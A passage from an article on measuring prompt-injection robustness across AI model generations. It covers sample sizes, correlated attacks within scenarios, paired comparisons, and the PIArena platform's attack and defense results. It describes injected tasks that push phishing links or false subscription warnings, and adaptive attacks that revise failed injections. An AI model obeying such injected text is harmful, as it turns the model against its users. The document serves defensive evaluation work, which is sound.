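Ruling out lower rates takes many more cases. By Kaur's calculation, a tester needs 299 clean cases to rule out a rate of 1% at the same confidence, and the same formula gives almost 3,000 for 0.1%. Showing that a new application has half the old one's rate is harder still. A clean result in 129 scenarios is less than twice as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. A tester needs 458 scenarios before a clean result is ten times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

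### Many attacks in few scenarios

These calculations assume independent cases, but attacks in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If an assistant has no reason to open the attacker's email, all 40 versions of that email will fail. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one of the tests.

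Gray Swan's July benchmark had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario. If results within a scenario had a correlation of ρ, the attacks would carry about as much information as

1,130 / (1 + 39ρ)

independent ones. That is about 230 if ρ is 0.1, and only 28 if all the attacks in a scenario share the same fate.

To allow for this, the tester can resample whole scenarios. A program draws 28 scenarios at random from the original 28, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every attack in the chosen scenarios, along with both applications' results, and calculates the difference in ASR. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases of them.

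Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling produces intervals that are too narrow when there are few items, and 28 scenarios are few. If no attack succeeds, every resample has an ASR of zero, so the interval has zero width. The tester can then use the number of scenarios to estimate how common weaknesses might still be. Even if all 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios failed, about 10% of similar scenarios could contain a weakness.

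Variation between runs is another source of error. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, reports that a model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. A simple check is to run the old application twice and analyze the results as if they came from two generations. If repeated checks often show an improvement, the confidence intervals are too narrow.

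### The cases on which the applications differ

When both applications face the same cases, the tester can compare them case by case. Here are invented results for 300 independent cases:

| | New application hijacked | New application not hijacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old application hijacked | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Old application not hijacked | 1 | 284 | 285 |
| Total | 6 | 294 | 300 |

The ASR fell from 5% to 2%. The two applications had the same result in 289 cases, so those cases favor neither. The new application did better in ten of the other 11. If the applications were equally robust, each of the 11 would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split of ten to one or worse, in either direction, would occur about 1.2% of the time. An exact test that treated the results as two unrelated samples would give about 7%, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a difference.

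The conclusion depends on very few runs. If the judge had wrongly reported a success in three of the ten cases that favor the new application, the 1.2% would also rise to 7%. A person should therefore read both runs of all 11 cases before anyone announces an improvement.

Miller gives a formula for the number of cases a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it becomes

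*n* = 7.85 × *V* / δ²,

where δ is the difference and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single case. To tell an ASR of 2% from one of 5%, δ is 0.03. If the applications' results are unrelated, *V* is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.067, and each application needs about 585 cases. If the results overlap as much as in the table, *V* is only 0.036 and about 310 shared cases are enough. The real number is somewhat higher, because the formula is rough when so few cases differ.

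Grouping attacks by scenario raises the required sample sizes further. With ten attacks per scenario and a correlation of 0.1 between attacks in the same scenario, the 585 cases become about 1,110 attacks in 111 scenarios. Most of the tests in the INFUSE and Arena comparisons had far fewer scenarios, which is acceptable for differences of 20 points but not three.

Running each case several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the responses. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference fell from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals (2025)* reports that pairing and averaging together can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable. Repetition can't make up for a lack of variety in the cases, though.

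If a test finds no significant difference, the applications may still differ. To claim that a cheaper new model is no less robust, a vendor should set a margin before testing, such as two percentage points, and show that the whole confidence interval for any increase in ASR lies below it.

### What PIArena standardizes

Much of the work in such a comparison is getting different attacks, defenses and test cases to run together. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that handles this. Every test case lists the user's instruction, the outside text, the injected task and the right answers in the same format. Attacks and defenses connect through standard interfaces, and an evaluator measures both utility and ASR. A tester can therefore change only the model or only the defense, as the two-by-two design requires.

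The platform's own collection has 1,700 cases in 13 datasets, including question answering, summarization and code. The injected tasks imitate real attackers' goals, such as adding a phishing link or falsely telling the user that a subscription has expired. The table gives average results for a small Qwen model with some of the defenses. The direct attack uses the injected instruction alone, while the adaptive attack rewrites the instruction using ten strategies and revises it when it fails.

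| Defense | Utility score, no attack | ASR, direct attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 0.74 | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.58 | 4% | 21% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer, which removes suspicious text, seems very effective until attackers adapt to it. Attention Tracker, a detector, stops nearly all attacks, but it also rejects so much harmless text that few people would use the product.

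Testing both generations with one adaptive attack isn't enough, because a different attack can reverse their ranking. On a set of news articles, one adaptive attack succeeded 44% of the time against SecAlign++ and 68% against a filter called DataFilter. GCG, an attack that uses the model's internal workings, succeeded 86% of the time against SecAlign++ and 4% against DataFilter.

PIArena also compares commercial models, including two generations from OpenAI. On 200 questions, the direct attack succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o and 70% against GPT-5. That 22-point gap is far too large to be chance. The 6-point gap between GPT-4o-mini (76%) and GPT-5 could easily be chance, though a case-by-case comparison might rule that out.

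These results fall well short of a full comparison of generations. They come from one dataset and one unadapted attack. GPT-5 wrote the injected tasks, so the attacks were not independent of the models under test, and it is hard to guess which model this favored. A small Qwen model judged every response. Geng and colleagues found it 98% accurate on 100 samples, but its errors may still have differed between models.

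The platform also lets the tester set the attacker's budget. The adaptive attack stops at its first success, so it averaged about one round per case against one defense and 4.6 against SecAlign++. Stopping early is fair if every defense faces the same maximum number of rounds, but ASR alone doesn't show how many the attack needed. Most of PIArena's own cases also test one written response rather than a series of actions. Geng and colleagues did run its defenses on AgentDojo and other agent benchmarks, but mostly against those benchmarks' fixed attacks.

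### Keeping a test or renewing it

A fixed test makes it easy to compare releases over several years, because the cases never change and the tester can pair the results case by case. But developers can train on published attacks, and scores eventually cluster near zero. On the older benchmark Open-Prompt-Injection, Geng and colleagues found that PISanitizer, SecAlign++ and DataFilter all kept the attack success rate at 7% or lower. A tester using only that benchmark would hardly see a difference between them.

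Updating a test keeps it current with attackers' methods, but a fair comparison requires running the old model on the updated test too, as with new rounds of Gray Swan's competition. This is possible because a model with unchanged parameters stays the same from year to year. Open-weight models are especially useful as permanent reference points because nobody can withdraw them. A hosted model is less reliable for this purpose, since its vendor may retire it or change the safeguards around it.

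If the old model is no longer available, a shared subset of cases can link the two versions of the test. Suppose the old model had an ASR of 20% on 100 cases that the tester keeps for the new version. The new model has an ASR of 5% on those cases and 20% on the newly written ones, so the odds that attacks on it succeed are 4.75 times as high on the new cases (0.25 compared with 0.053). If the new cases are harder for the old model by the same factor, its odds there would be 0.25 × 4.75, or 1.19, which corresponds to an ASR of about 54%. The fair comparison on the new cases is then between an estimated 54% for the old model and 20% for the new one, even though each model's published score might be 20%.

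The estimate is very uncertain because five successes in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. That range alone puts the old model's estimated ASR between 33% and 74%. A useful link needs several hundred shared cases that cover the same surfaces and kinds of attack as the full test.

It also fails if the new model was trained on the shared cases. The new model would then do unusually well on them, the new cases would seem harder than they are, and the old model's estimated ASR would be too high. The tester can reduce this risk by keeping the shared cases private and replacing some of them in each version. PIArena's designers want other researchers to keep adding datasets and attacks, which will help it stay current. But anyone who uses it to follow progress should record which cases went into each score, because adding a harder dataset would raise the average ASR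 of a model that hadn't changed.
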